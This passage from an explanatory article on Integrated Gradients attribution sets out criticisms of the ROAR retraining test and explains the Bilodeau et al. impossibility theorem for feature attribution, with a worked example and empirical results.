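A more serious objection is that the test may measure how scattered a map's top pixels are rather than how important they are. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a new network can often infer an isolated missing pixel from those around it. IG's scattered pixels leave many such gaps, while a smooth map removes whole regions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a result that fits this explanation. On small CIFAR10 photographs, removing up to 70% of the pixels in IG's order did not lower the retrained accuracy. Smoother maps did better, and smoothing one method's maps brought its results level with the best.

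Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, made the objection more precise. They altered finished maps without using the network or the data, so the altered maps could not contain more information about the network than the originals. The ROAR scores often improved anyway, and blurrier maps tended to score better. They found the same pattern in ROAD, a variant of the test.

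*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues to the correct class. If a map picks out the outline of a bird, for instance, the grey pixels form the shape of a bird. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of some redundant information is removed. ROAR shows that IG's top pixels rarely hold information missing from the rest of the picture, but the original network may still have used them.

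### The impossibility theorem

The last criticism is a mathematical proof by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider a user who wants to know how the score would respond if one pixel changed within a certain range around its present value. They prove that, for sufficiently flexible networks, no method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as IG does, can guarantee a better answer than random guessing.

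The argument is easiest to follow with a single input, equal to 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline. By completeness, IG's attribution is then f(1) − f(0). All four functions below have f(1) = 1.

| Function | IG attribution | Slope at the image |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 3x − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | −1 |
| 2x − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 − x + 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 |

The first three functions get the same attribution, although a small increase in x raises the first, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged. The first and last functions behave identically from 0.5 to 1 but get different attributions because they differ near the baseline. In general, one can give a pixel any attribution by changing the network elsewhere while leaving it unchanged around the image.

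The theorem makes two main assumptions. The baseline must lie outside the range that the user asks about, and the class of possible networks must include all the piecewise-linear functions the construction needs. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption. The conclusion is about sensitivity, the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity, the chance of not reporting one that is absent. For any rule that looks only at the attribution,

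specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

when both refer to the worst case. Tossing a coin achieves the same bound.

For very small changes to a pixel, the plain gradient succeeds where IG fails, because the user wants to know the slope, which the gradient measures. This is consistent with the original case for IG, which was about explaining how the score came to differ from its baseline value. The theorem shows that such an explanation doesn't reveal how the score would respond to a change in the pixel, so a positive attribution doesn't mean that brightening the pixel would raise the score.

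A worst-case result does not show whether trained networks behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues first checked a simple family of functions, ax^n − x with a random coefficient a, and found that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of several real datasets. On three collections of small images, IG with 20 samples was close to random guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering a pixel would increase the score, and whether the score was unusually sensitive to that pixel.

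The same was true of all the other methods, including the plain gradient. The image experiments therefore give no reason to go back to plain gradients for such questions, although the gradient sometimes did much better than IG on tabular data. The tests changed one pixel at a time by at most 10% of its range. Kavak and Wachinger's faithfulness correlation involves thousands of values and larger changes, and IG with 16 Gaussian baselines reached 0.207 on it. IG attributions can thus help predict the effects of large changes to groups of pixels, but even the best version does so only weakly.

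Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then running the network on altered inputs to answer it. In their example, a user wants to know whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are guaranteed to detect a real effect more than 90% of the time and give no false positives. IG needs far fewer runs but has no such guarantee. A user who only wants to know what happens when the watermark disappears can paint over it and run the network once, as the Google researchers did with the background of the reflex camera.
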